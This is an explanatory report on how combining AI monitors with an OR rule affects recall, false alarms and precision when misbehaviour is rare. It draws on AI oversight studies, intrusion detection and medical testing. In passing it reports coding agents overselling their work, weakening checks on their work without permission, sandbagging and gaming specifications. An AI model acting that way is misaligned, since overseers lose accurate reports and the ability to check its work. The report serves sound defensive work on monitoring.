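# Combining AI monitors with an OR rule: recall, false alarms and precision when misbehaviour is rare

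## What a monitor's flag tells you when misbehaviour is rare

An AI monitor is a model, a small classifier or a fixed rule that reads an AI system's output or activity and flags it as suspicious or scores how suspicious it is. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch both users who want help with crimes and models that misbehave, such as a coding agent that reports passing tests it never ran. Every monitor misses some of what it looks for, so developers often run several side by side. The simplest way to combine them is the OR rule, which flags a case if at least one monitor flags it. The combination catches at least as much as its best member, but it also raises every false alarm that any member raises. Since most of what monitors read is harmless, false alarms can outnumber real cases, at the extreme by thousands to one.

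Even for a single monitor, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common misbehaviour is among the cases it screens. With the same error rates, nine in ten of a monitor's flags can be correct in one setting and fewer than one in a thousand in another, where misbehaviour is much rarer.

### What monitors read and what they look for

The most familiar kind is the text monitor, a second language model that reads the monitored model's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a paper on catching users who seek help with hacking, says that text monitors can be precise but that frequent calls to the second model add expense and delay. A probe avoids most of that expense. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes these numbers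 anyway, so scoring them takes little extra compute, but probes on their own are less accurate than language-model classifiers. A fixed rule is simpler still. The monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks each event in an agent's dialogue against written conditions, one of which concerns the user's consent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors, in the form of separate classifiers on inputs and outputs, as standard for frontier models (the most capable ones).

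Monitors vary widely in what they screen for. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for language-model monitors, sorts misbehaviour into safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looks at agents that exploit their task in unintended ways and at sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Other monitors look for agents that an outsider has hijacked by planting instructions in a web page or an e-mail. Some check only one narrow kind of output. For example, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as detectors of invented references in scientific papers.

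Developers ordinarily run more than one monitor to save compute or to widen coverage. They save compute by pairing a lightweight probe that reads everything with a slower, more accurate text monitor as a second check. On coverage, Kim and colleagues note that each available citation checker flags a different kind of error, so a venue that picks one misses the kinds it doesn't flag. The gaps can be large. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether monitors could predict, from a series of innocent-looking early steps, that an agent was heading for an unethical act. Specialised guardrail models, which companies train to recognise open abuse, missed most of these cases, averaging between 0.18 and 0.26 on the F1 score (a blend of recall and precision that runs from 0 to 1). A linear probe reached 0.77, and the better general-purpose language models scored above 0.8.

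Computer security researchers had proposed the same idea by 1988. They suggested combining the two main styles of intrusion detection, one that matches known attacks and one that reacts to anything unusual.

### Four outcomes, and the rates built from them

Each screened case is either misbehaviour or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of cases with each outcome for a hypothetical monitor that screens 100,000 cases, 100 of which are misbehaviour.

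| | Real misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate and written π, is the share of all screened cases that are misbehaviour, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall, written t, is the share of misbehaviour cases that the monitor flags, here 90 in 100. The false-positive rate, written f, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misbehaviour, here 90 in 1,089, or 8.3%.

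Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single column of the table. Precision comes from a row, which includes both columns, so it changes when the relative size of the columns changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

Terms differ between fields and sometimes mislead. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports a miss rate, which is 1 − t. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, the fixed-rule monitor has "100% precision" because it raised no verdict on the benign dialogues, 50 in each case study. In this report's terms, that is a false-positive rate of zero in a small sample. Unlike precision, a false-positive rate does not change as violations become rarer.

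Under the OR rule, or union rule, the ensemble flags a case if at least one monitor does. Under the AND rule, every monitor must flag it. A k-of-n rule requires at least k flags from n monitors, so OR is the case k = 1 and AND is the case k = n. Score averaging takes the mean of the monitors' suspicion scores and flags a case when the mean passes a threshold. Under any of these rules, the ensemble has one recall and one false-positive rate, so everything below applies to it as it does to a single monitor. Compared with using any one of the monitors alone, OR can raise both rates or leave them unchanged, but it cannot lower either.

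### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor screens N cases. Of these, πN are real, and the monitor flags a share t of them, which makes πtN true flags. The remaining (1 − π)N cases are harmless, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which makes (1 − π)fN false ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

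This is Bayes' rule applied to a yes-or-no test. *PreAct-Bench* gives an example based on earlier studies of real traffic to language models, in which about 8% of user queries were malicious. Among 100 such queries, a detector that flags 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones would flag about 7 of the 8 malicious queries and about 9 of the 92 benign ones, so its precision is 44%. More than half its flags are wrong, even though most people would call those rates good and 8% is a high prevalence for this subject.

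The formula is easier to think with in terms of odds. The odds that a case is real are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is harmless. Before any flag they are π / (1 − π). After a flag they are precision / (1 − precision), and putting in the formula above gives:

odds after a flag = odds before × t/f

The ratio t/f is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which measures how much evidence the flag provides. The invented monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Its flag is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds of misbehaviour from 1:999 to 90:999, so the case is still probably harmless.

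A monitor with high recall can still have a low likelihood ratio. Kim and colleagues measured recall and false-positive rates for a range of citation checkers. GPT-5.1 with access to bibliographic databases caught 96.7% of the invented references but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, so its flag only about doubles the odds that a reference is invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro without database access caught only 47.6%, but its false-positive rate was 5.0%, so its flag multiplies those odds by 9.5. If 2% of references are invented, the first checker has a precision of 4.0% and the second about 16%. On the benchmark, where 54% of the references are invented, about seven in ten of the first checker's flags are correct.

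When misbehaviour is rare, the formula simplifies. Once π is well below f/t, the true flags are so few that they hardly add to the total, 1 − π is close to 1, and the denominator is nearly f alone. What remains is:

precision ≈ π × t/f

Precision is then proportional to prevalence. Make the event ten times rarer and precision falls tenfold. Here is the invented monitor again, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01 throughout:

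| Prevalence | Precision | π × t/f | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | does not apply | 0.1 |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.89% | 0.90% | 111 |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1,111 |

Precision falls smoothly as misbehaviour becomes rarer. It passes through one half where π equals f / (t + f), about 1.1% for this monitor, with no abrupt change at that point. If misbehaviour is half as common as a developer expected, there are about twice as many false alarms per real case. People often speak of precision "collapsing" at low prevalence, which is fair if they mean this proportional fall rather than a sudden drop.

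The approximation also shows that the false-positive rate matters more than recall. Recall cannot exceed 1, so a monitor that already catches half of the misbehaviour can at most double its precision by catching more. The false-positive rate has no such limit, and cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises precision a hundredfold in the range where the approximation holds.

When the monitor does not flag a case, the odds of misbehaviour fall to (1 − t) / (1 − f) times their earlier value, about a tenth for the monitor in the table. Of the 98,911 unflagged cases, ten are real misbehaviour. That is reassuring for most purposes, but mostly because misbehaviour was already rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in about 99.9% of all cases.

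### One detector on three pools

The formula is simple, but people still treat precision as a fixed property of the detector and assume that a figure measured in one setting will hold in another. They seldom discover the mistake, because anyone who could tell the false detections from the true ones would not need the detector. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case in finance where the detections can be checked against an outside record.

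Their detector scanned prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index for sudden jumps, to find when official economic news came out. The release dates are public, so every detection could be checked against them. The same detector ran on three pools of candidate dates. The first held the scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, all of which brought an announcement, so prevalence was 1.00. The second held the first Friday of each month, when employment figures usually appear, and had a prevalence of 0.82. The third held the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, a wide window for inflation figures, and had a prevalence of 0.105.

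| Pool | Prevalence | Detections | False detections | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 1.00 | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| First Fridays | 0.82 | 122 | 11 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 | 0.105 | 596 | 487 | 81.7% |

The detector's measured precision was 1.000 on the first pool, 0.910 on the second and 0.183 on the third. Someone who validated it on the first two pools and averaged the results would have expected about 0.955 on the third. Bayes' rule gave 0.177, using the third pool's prevalence and recall and the detector's false-positive rate.

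Because of a bug, the detector compared a price move over two minutes with the typical variation over one second, without adjusting for the difference in time, so it fired on 36.1% of ordinary windows. With a recall of about 0.66 in the third pool, a detection there multiplied the odds of a real announcement by less than two. The first pool could not have exposed the bug, because every candidate in it was a real announcement and precision would have been perfect at any false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues go as far as to say that validation at high prevalence is close to no evidence about behaviour at low prevalence.

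A simulation compared the faulty detector with one that made the time adjustment. Both thresholds looked strict, but the false-positive rate was 0.361 for the faulty detector and 0.0027 for the adjusted one. With real events in 2% of windows, precision was 0.053 for the faulty detector and 0.882 for the adjusted one.

The three-pool comparison tested only the false-positive rate, because the formula is an identity and the recall used to calculate the 0.177 was measured in the same pool being tested. Huang and colleagues derived a false-positive rate of 0.361 from the detector's threshold, and the counts in the third pool imply about 0.347. The study covers one financial instrument and one badly broken detector, and its numbers don't apply to AI monitors. It does show how large the mistake can be when competent people make it, and that nobody could have seen it from the list of detections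 alone.

A monitor's recall and false-positive rate carry over to a new setting only if the real cases of misbehaviour and the harmless cases there are of the same kinds as before. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested this on detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When they kept prevalence at 2% and changed only how many of the harmless sessions were hard cases, the kind that resemble attacks, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. Depending on the mix, a flag from this detector multiplied the odds that a session was hijacked by between about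 2 and about 6.5.

By the formula, that detector's usual precision of 0.076 would drop to 0.0040 if one session in a thousand were hijacked, or roughly 250 false alerts per true one. Attacks are rarely this uncommon in published tests. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations of similar detectors, and that no evaluation varied the share. A practical reason for these high shares is that real incidents with reliable labels are hard to find. METR released a labelled set of 10,919 agent transcripts in 2025 because no such public set existed for realistic agent work.

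### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The standard account of this problem for security alarms is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It argues that an intrusion detector is limited far more by how well it avoids flagging harmless activity than by how well it recognises attacks. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging a test for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

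Axelsson's main argument concerns a small computer network with a few dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, and therefore treats ten records as one event. Two of the resulting 100,000 daily events are intrusions, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000.

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. A more realistic recall of 70% lowers precision by eight points, to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate lowers it far more. At 1 in 1,000, or about 100 false alarms a day, precision is around 2% even with perfect recall, and Axelsson writes that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

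The evidence for how people respond to false alarms was thinner. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who could tolerate at most 50% of alarms being false. There were no experiments on intrusion alarms to support this figure, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that it was generous, and that most operators would lose faith in the alarm well before half of its alarms were false. Even if there are few enough alarms to investigate every one, an officer who has learned that they are usually false may stop investigating.

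Axelsson then compared the requirement with the published performance of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would leave between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand correct. A few came close to the target, but on test data that may not have resembled real traffic. Those results are 25 years old and are not evidence against current AI monitors, but the requirement still applies because it follows from the prevalence and the formula. Axelsson also expected it to become harder to meet, since faster computers produce more records to screen while intrusions need not increase as fast.

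A flag with a precision of 2% is still informative. In Axelsson's network, it raises the probability of an intrusion a thousandfold, from 0.002% to 2%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, starts from the resulting dilemma that acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The response a 2% flag justifies depends on how much work it takes to investigate and how much harm a missed case would do, and both differ between a suspicious transcript and a suspected software flaw.

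### How rare is AI misbehaviour?

Axelsson had to assume a prevalence, but there are now measurements for coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the research group Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions in which an AI agent wrote or changed software. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Transluce looked for overselling, where the agent gives the user a materially more favourable impression of its work than the evidence in the session supports, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. It counted an instance as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

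| Behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The prevalence of misbehaviour in this table varies with the severity counted and the set of sessions. In the public sessions, overselling of any severity is about nineteen times as common as severe overselling. Severe overselling is about eighteen times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. The highest overselling rate is more than 300 times the lowest.

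The choice of population affects the measured rate of evasion partly for reasons that have little to do with how well the agents behave. Many coding sessions have no review for an agent to evade. One user in the public collection accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules about code review that the agents could break. Without that user's sessions, the headline rate would have been noticeably lower.

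Suppose the invented monitor, with its recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, is used to find severe overselling. On the public sessions its precision would be 62%, so a reviewer could reasonably treat each flag as probably real. On Transluce's own sessions its precision would be 8.3%. Anyone who tuned the monitor on public data and then used it in-house would repeat the three-pool mistake.

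The definition also affects how hard the harmless cases are to classify. When only severe overselling counts as misbehaviour, mild cases count as harmless and make up about a third of the harmless cases. Many of them are hard for a monitor to tell from the severe ones. If it flags one in ten of the mild cases and still only 1% of the other harmless cases, the false-positive rate rises to about 4%, and precision on the public sessions falls from 62% to 29%. A stricter definition therefore lowers precision both by making misbehaviour rarer and by making the harmless cases harder to distinguish from it. Kim and colleagues had a related difficulty with citations. Scientific venues have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with the wrong conference is an invented reference, and changing the answer changes which checker performs best.

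Prevalence also depends on what counts as one case. Transluce counted whole sessions. Prevalence is much lower for a monitor that judges an agent step by step. If a typical session had 200 steps and a bad session contained one bad step, a rate of 1.9% per session would be about 0.01% per step. Some monitors judge individual steps but flag whole sessions. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that Abbasi and colleagues also tested, uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user never set. It flags the session if any action is flagged, which is an OR rule over steps. With an open model as the judge, its precision at 2% prevalence was 0.096.

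Data on the rates of other kinds of misbehaviour is less complete. The company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found 53 with invented references, about 1.1%. The true rate is at least that high, since the audit may have missed some. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* describes malicious users, and the paper uses it only as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. The rate of deliberate sabotage by deployed models is presumably far lower than any of these, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

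Transluce's percentages also need care because they come from a language model, Claude Opus 5, which judged the sessions using a detailed written rubric. While the researchers were refining that rubric, a second model argued against each severe verdict, and they reviewed the disagreements by hand. They rightly prioritised avoiding false positives among the severe cases. Still, the judge's flag rate is πt + (1 − π)f, which includes both true and false flags. The rarer the behaviour, the more an estimate of its prevalence depends on the judge's false-positive rate. If the judge caught 90% of the severe evasions and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, a flag rate of 1.9% would correspond to a true prevalence of about 1.0%, and slightly more than half of the reported cases would be false. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same flag rate would correspond to a true prevalence of about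 2.0%.

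## How the OR rule changes hits and false alarms

Adding a monitor to an ensemble under the OR rule lowers precision if it raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor than recall. This nearly always happens when the monitors are of similar quality, because there is soon little misbehaviour left to catch but still plenty of harmless cases that a new monitor could flag by mistake.

### The error rates of a union

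The calculation is easiest under conditional independence, which means that among misbehaviour cases, and separately among harmless ones, one monitor's flag doesn't change the chance that another will flag. Real monitors tend to make some of the same errors, so independence is only a baseline.

Take a harmful transcript that n monitors read. The OR rule misses it only if every monitor misses it. Monitor i does so with probability 1 − tᵢ, and under independence these probabilities multiply. The ensemble's recall is whatever remains:

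recall = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…(1 − tₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − tᵢ)

A harmless transcript escapes a flag only if every monitor passes it, so the false-positive rate has the same form:

false-positive rate = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the same two formulas for medical tests, in terms of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 − f).

For two monitors, the false-positive rate multiplies out to f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. If both rates are 0.5%, the last term is only 0.0025%, so the combined rate is 0.9975%, almost the plain sum. When the rates are small, each new monitor therefore adds nearly its whole false-positive rate to the total. Recall doesn't add up like this, because the tᵢ are large. If two monitors each catch 60% of misbehaviour, the second can only add cases from the 40% that the first missed. Under independence it catches 60% of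 those, which adds 24 percentage points to recall.

The OR rule's false-positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual monitors' rates, whether or not the monitors' errors are independent. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* lists this property for pairs of medical tests.

### Five monitors and a million transcripts

Suppose, for illustration, that a company screens 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful (a prevalence of 0.01%). It has five monitors with independent errors, each with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table adds the monitors one at a time.

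| Monitors under OR | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5,000 | 1.19% | 83 |
| 2 | 84 | 9,970 | 0.84% | 207 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 14,920 | 0.62% | 516 |
| 4 | 97.4 | 19,850 | 0.49% | 1,280 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 24,750 | 0.40% | 3,190 |

Five monitors find 99 of the 100 harmful transcripts, compared with 60 for a single monitor. A company that badly wants to avoid misses may welcome this large gain, but the five also raise about 19,750 more false alarms. Precision falls to a third of what it was, and reviewers see 250 false alarms for every real case.

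The monitors contribute unevenly, which the average does not show. The second monitor finds 24 more harmful transcripts and the fifth finds 1.5, yet each adds close to 5,000 false alarms. Someone deciding whether to add a fifth monitor should look at the last column rather than the precision of the whole ensemble. Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002) recommend a similar comparison in *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*. They first compare the likelihood ratios of the combined test and of one component. If neither test is clearly better, they compare the expected numbers of extra true positives and extra false positives.

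The OR rule saves very little computing. Once one monitor has flagged a transcript, the others needn't read it, but the first monitor doesn't flag 99.5% of transcripts, and these go on to the second. The five monitors make about 4.95 million readings, compared with 5 million if every monitor read every transcript.

An experiment with AI agents shows the same ceiling on recall. In *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 cameras in a simulated room, each with its own vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. They asked each model whether its image showed a given object, and the team answered yes if any model did. Individually, the models wrongly said yes for only 7.0% of absent objects, but the team did so for about 20.1% with four cameras and about 53.4% with 32. The published accuracies imply that recall was already about 98%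 with four cameras, which left almost no room to improve, and it reached about 100% with 32.

If the models had made errors independently at a rate of 7.0%, the 32-camera team would have been wrong about 90% of absent objects. The actual share was lower, so the models were clearly making some of their mistakes on the same objects. This overlap slowed the growth in false alarms but did not stop it. A stricter prompt removed between 34% and 47% of the false alarms, but the team's accuracy still fell by more than twelve points between four and 32 cameras.

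### How a balanced test set hides the loss

A developer who tried the five monitors on a test set that was half harmful would see precision fall only slightly, from 99.2% to 97.6%, while recall rose from 60% to 99%.

| Prevalence | Precision, one monitor | Precision, OR of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| 8.1% | 91% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 1.19% | 0.40% |

A flag from one monitor has a likelihood ratio of 120, and a flag from the OR of five has a ratio of 40, so in every row the odds that a flagged case is real are a third as high with the OR rule. On the balanced set, the odds fall from 120:1 to 40:1, but precision barely changes because it is close to 100% in both cases. At a prevalence of 0.01%, precision is nearly proportional to the odds, so it also falls to about a third of its single-monitor value.

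Summary scores such as F1 can rank monitors in the opposite order on balanced data and on real traffic. On the balanced set, F1 rises from 0.75 for one monitor to 0.98 for the OR of five, but at the real prevalence it falls from 0.023 to 0.008. A developer who picks the combination with the best F1 on a balanced benchmark will therefore choose the OR of five over the single monitor, which scores higher on real traffic. Developers do use F1 to compare monitors, but I don't think it is a good guide in either setting, because it ignores how serious a miss or a false alarm is.

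Balanced sets are common because they give a precise measure of recall from few cases. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that follow an agent step by step, tests them on 108 runs in which the agent went wrong and 108 clean ones. It then recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of bad runs in its full collection of 7,935. This is the right correction, but 8.1% is still 810 times the prevalence in the example above. The recalculation also relies on very few false alarms, because there are only 108 clean runs. On average, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 0.5 of them, and the OR of five such monitors would flag between two and three.

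### Unique flags decide what happens to precision

The example assumed independent, identical monitors. A more general result holds without either assumption and gives a simple test for whether adding a monitor will raise or lower precision.

Let A be the existing monitor, or an existing ensemble treated as one monitor, with recall t_A and false-positive rate f_A. Add a monitor B. Some of B's flags fall on cases that A has already flagged, and under the OR rule these change nothing. What matters is B's unique flags, the cases that B flags and A doesn't. Let u be the share of all misbehaviour that falls among them, and v the share of all harmless cases. The union's recall is then exactly t_A + u and its false-positive rate exactly f_A + v, however the monitors' errors are related. Its likelihood ratio is:

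(t_A + u) / (f_A + v) = w × (t_A / f_A) + (1 − w) × (u / v), where w = f_A / (f_A + v)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The first term becomes t_A / (f_A + v) and the second becomes u / (f_A + v), and their sum is the left-hand side.

So the union's likelihood ratio is a weighted average of two others, the ratio of A's flags and the ratio of B's unique flags. The weights are the shares of the union's false alarms that come from each. An average lies between the things it averages, so adding B raises the likelihood ratio only if u/v is greater than t_A/f_A. At any given prevalence, precision rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, which means that the same test settles precision too. B raises precision if its unique flags are better evidence than A's flags, and lowers it if they are worse. (If B's unique flags include real cases and no harmless ones, v is zero and precision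 always rises.)

B's own precision does not appear anywhere in this test. A monitor can be excellent by itself and still lower the precision of the ensemble, if its good flags mostly duplicate ones the ensemble already has. Under independence this is what usually happens, because the ratio for the unique flags becomes:

u/v = (t_B / f_B) × (1 − t_A) / (1 − f_A)

Since f_A is small, the likelihood ratio of the flags that only B raises is roughly B's own likelihood ratio times the share of misbehaviour that A misses. Suppose A and B both have a recall of 0.6, but A has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and B has one of 0.3%. B is the better monitor, with a ratio of 200 against A's 120. But the flags that only B raises have a ratio of about 80, so adding B to A lowers the ratio from 120 to 105. To raise A's precision, B would need a ratio of about 300, which at the same recall means a false-positive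 rate of 0.2% or less.

If two independent monitors are both better than chance, joining them with OR therefore gives lower precision than the more precise monitor has alone. The combination can avoid this loss only if the monitors are dependent in a helpful way, for example if they share false alarms but catch different misbehaviour.

In the five-monitor example, the first monitor's flags have a ratio of 120. The flags that the second to fifth monitors add have ratios of 48, 19, 7.8 and 3.1. The fifth monitor adds 1.5 hits and 4,900 false alarms. Its flags multiply the odds that a transcript is harmful by 3.1, which raises a 1 in 10,000 chance to about 3 in 10,000.

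The fifth monitor is identical to the other four, so removing any one of the five would have the same effect. Each monitor flags about 1.5 harmful transcripts and 4,900 harmless ones that the other four do not flag. Together, these lone flags account for about 24,500 of the 24,750 false alarms but only 8 of the 99 hits, so rules that require a second flag, such as 2-of-5 voting, are worth considering.

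### The same rules added to two different models

The value of a monitor's unique flags can depend heavily on what the ensemble already has, as one published example shows. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for groups of cooperating AI agents that uses an OR rule to combine a language model, a set of fixed rules and a check on the agents' behaviour. The researchers tested this combination on 500 attacks and 500 harmless cases, using two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, in turn.

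The rules found no attacks that Gemma 4 had missed and raised 27 new false alarms, increasing the false-positive rate from 11.4% to 16.8%. The behavioural check made no difference.

Qwen3 was more cautious, catching only 43.4% of the attacks and flagging 2.2% of the harmless cases. Adding the rules and the behavioural check caught 59 more attacks, most of them easy ones that the rules could match, and raised 47 more false alarms. Recall rose to 55.2% and F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.662. The researchers reasonably describe the extra components as compensating for a conservative model.

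By the test above, though, the added flags are weak evidence of an attack. Qwen3's own flags have a likelihood ratio of about 20. The flags that only the rules or the behavioural check raised, on 59 attacks and 47 harmless cases, have a ratio of 1.3, so they hardly change the odds. The combination as a whole has a ratio of 4.8. If attacks made up 1% of real traffic, precision would drop from about 17% for Qwen3 alone to 4.6% for the combination. The combination may still be the better choice for someone who must not miss the easy attacks, but the rise in F1 on a balanced set doesn't show that it is.

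### Long transcripts and repeated readings

A single monitor acts as an OR rule if it gets several chances to flag the same case, as AlignmentCheck does when it judges every step of a session. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. To keep the rate for whole sessions at 1%, the false-positive rate per check would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

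The likelihood ratio also shrinks. Suppose a bad session has one bad step among its 200 and the monitor catches a bad step 60% of the time. A flag on a single step has a likelihood ratio of 600. At the session level, the monitor flags 67% of bad sessions (some only because of a false alarm on a harmless step) and 18% of good ones, so the ratio is 3.7.

Counting false alarms by session gives a higher rate than counting them by step, but it doesn't lower precision, because a session is much more likely than a step to contain misbehaviour. If one session in 1,000 is bad, then one step in 200,000 is, and precision is 0.30% for flagged steps and 0.37% for flagged sessions. Grouping flags by session doesn't create more false alarms. However, a rate of 0.1% per step far understates the share of harmless sessions the monitor will flag, which matters a great deal if a flag halts the agent.

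*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this difference for a probe that looks for signs that an agent is about to reveal a secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of an agent's calls in ordinary, benign sessions. Sessions in which another agent asked for the secret but never got it had a median of 23 calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of these sessions would contain at least one flag. The measured figure was 59%, because false flags tended to cluster in the same sessions. A monitor that stopped the agent at every flag would still have halted most of these sessions, even though nothing leaked in them.

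Cancer screening has the same problem over a longer period. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models people who take a stool test every two years from the age of 50. The test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people each time, but about 18% of those who are healthy at 50 would have a false positive by 74. With yearly tests, the figure is about 30%. *Cumulative incidence of false positive results* reports on a large American trial that repeated tests for several cancers. After 14 tests, 60.4% of men and 48.8% of women had received at least one false positive. If the errors are independent, an average false-positive rate of about 6% per test would produce the figure for men.

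If a language model gives varying verdicts on the same transcript, a developer can run it several times and flag the transcript if any run flags it. This raises recall only if the model's misses are partly random. If the model misses a case because it can't recognise that kind of misbehaviour, running it again will mostly add false alarms.

A repeated stool test for bowel cancer in patients with symptoms gave a similar result. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined 1,309 people who had taken the test twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of the other 1,299 people. Counting a positive result on either test found no more cancers and added 48 false positives, bringing the total to 177. The increase in false alarms is clear enough, but ten cancers are far too few to prove that a repeat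 test never helps, and Fanshawe and colleagues stress that uncertainty.

A developer who gives a monitor more sources to consult may be adding members to an OR rule without noticing. Kim and colleagues attribute the many false alarms from GPT-5.1 with database access to the model's tendency to flag a reference as invented as soon as any one database has no match for it, even though no database covers everything. To check this explanation, they applied fixed rules to the results from three databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it gave a recall of 83.5% and a false-positive rate of 72.9%, so a flag multiplied the odds that a reference was invented by only 1.15. Flagging only references that all three lacked cut the false-positive rate to 4.9%, but recall fell to 25.1%.

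### "Believe the positive" and multiple testing

Doctors call the OR rule "believe the positive" when they combine two diagnostic tests and count either positive result as a positive diagnosis. They call the AND rule "believe the negative". Both terms appear in the keywords of Marshall's *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989). Citing that paper, Fanshawe and colleagues write that in most realistic cases believing the positive lowers precision and makes a negative result more trustworthy. They add that exceptions are possible when the tests' errors are strongly correlated and the strength of the correlation differs between sick and healthy patients. This agrees with the weighted average, which shows that precision can rise, depending on the unique flags.

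This effect also occurs in medical testing. *Use of multiple inflammatory marker tests in primary care* examined blood tests that family doctors use to check for inflammation. The C-reactive protein test alone gave false positives in 19.3% of the people tested. Counting a raised result on either that test or a plasma viscosity test increased the share to 32.5%, and the two tests together still caught only 60.6% of disease cases.

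When the tests are weak, the OR rule can remove nearly all the evidence that a positive result provides. Böttcher and Felder combine three tests for prostate cancer, assuming the tests are independent. A positive result on any one test has a likelihood ratio between 1.27 and 2.32. The OR of all three catches 99% of cancers but also flags 89% of healthy men, so a man with cancer is only 1.11 times as likely to be flagged as a healthy man. They conclude that the OR rule becomes attractive when disease is likely, because catching a few more cases is then worth more than avoiding false positives, and that when disease is rare it is better to require several tests to agree.

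Outside medicine, statisticians call this problem multiple testing. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and there is no effect to find in any of them, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64%, by the same formula as for the OR rule. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It works even when the tests aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false discovery can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test.

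A developer can apply the same remedy to monitors by making each one stricter as the ensemble grows. Setting each of the five monitors to a false-positive rate of 0.1% would hold the total to 0.5%, the rate of the original single monitor. Each would then catch less, but five independent monitors need a recall of only about 17% each to match the single monitor's 60%. At 30% each, they would catch 83% together. At the same number of false alarms, the OR rule can therefore catch substantially more than a single monitor. The problem in the running example comes from adding monitors without changing their thresholds.

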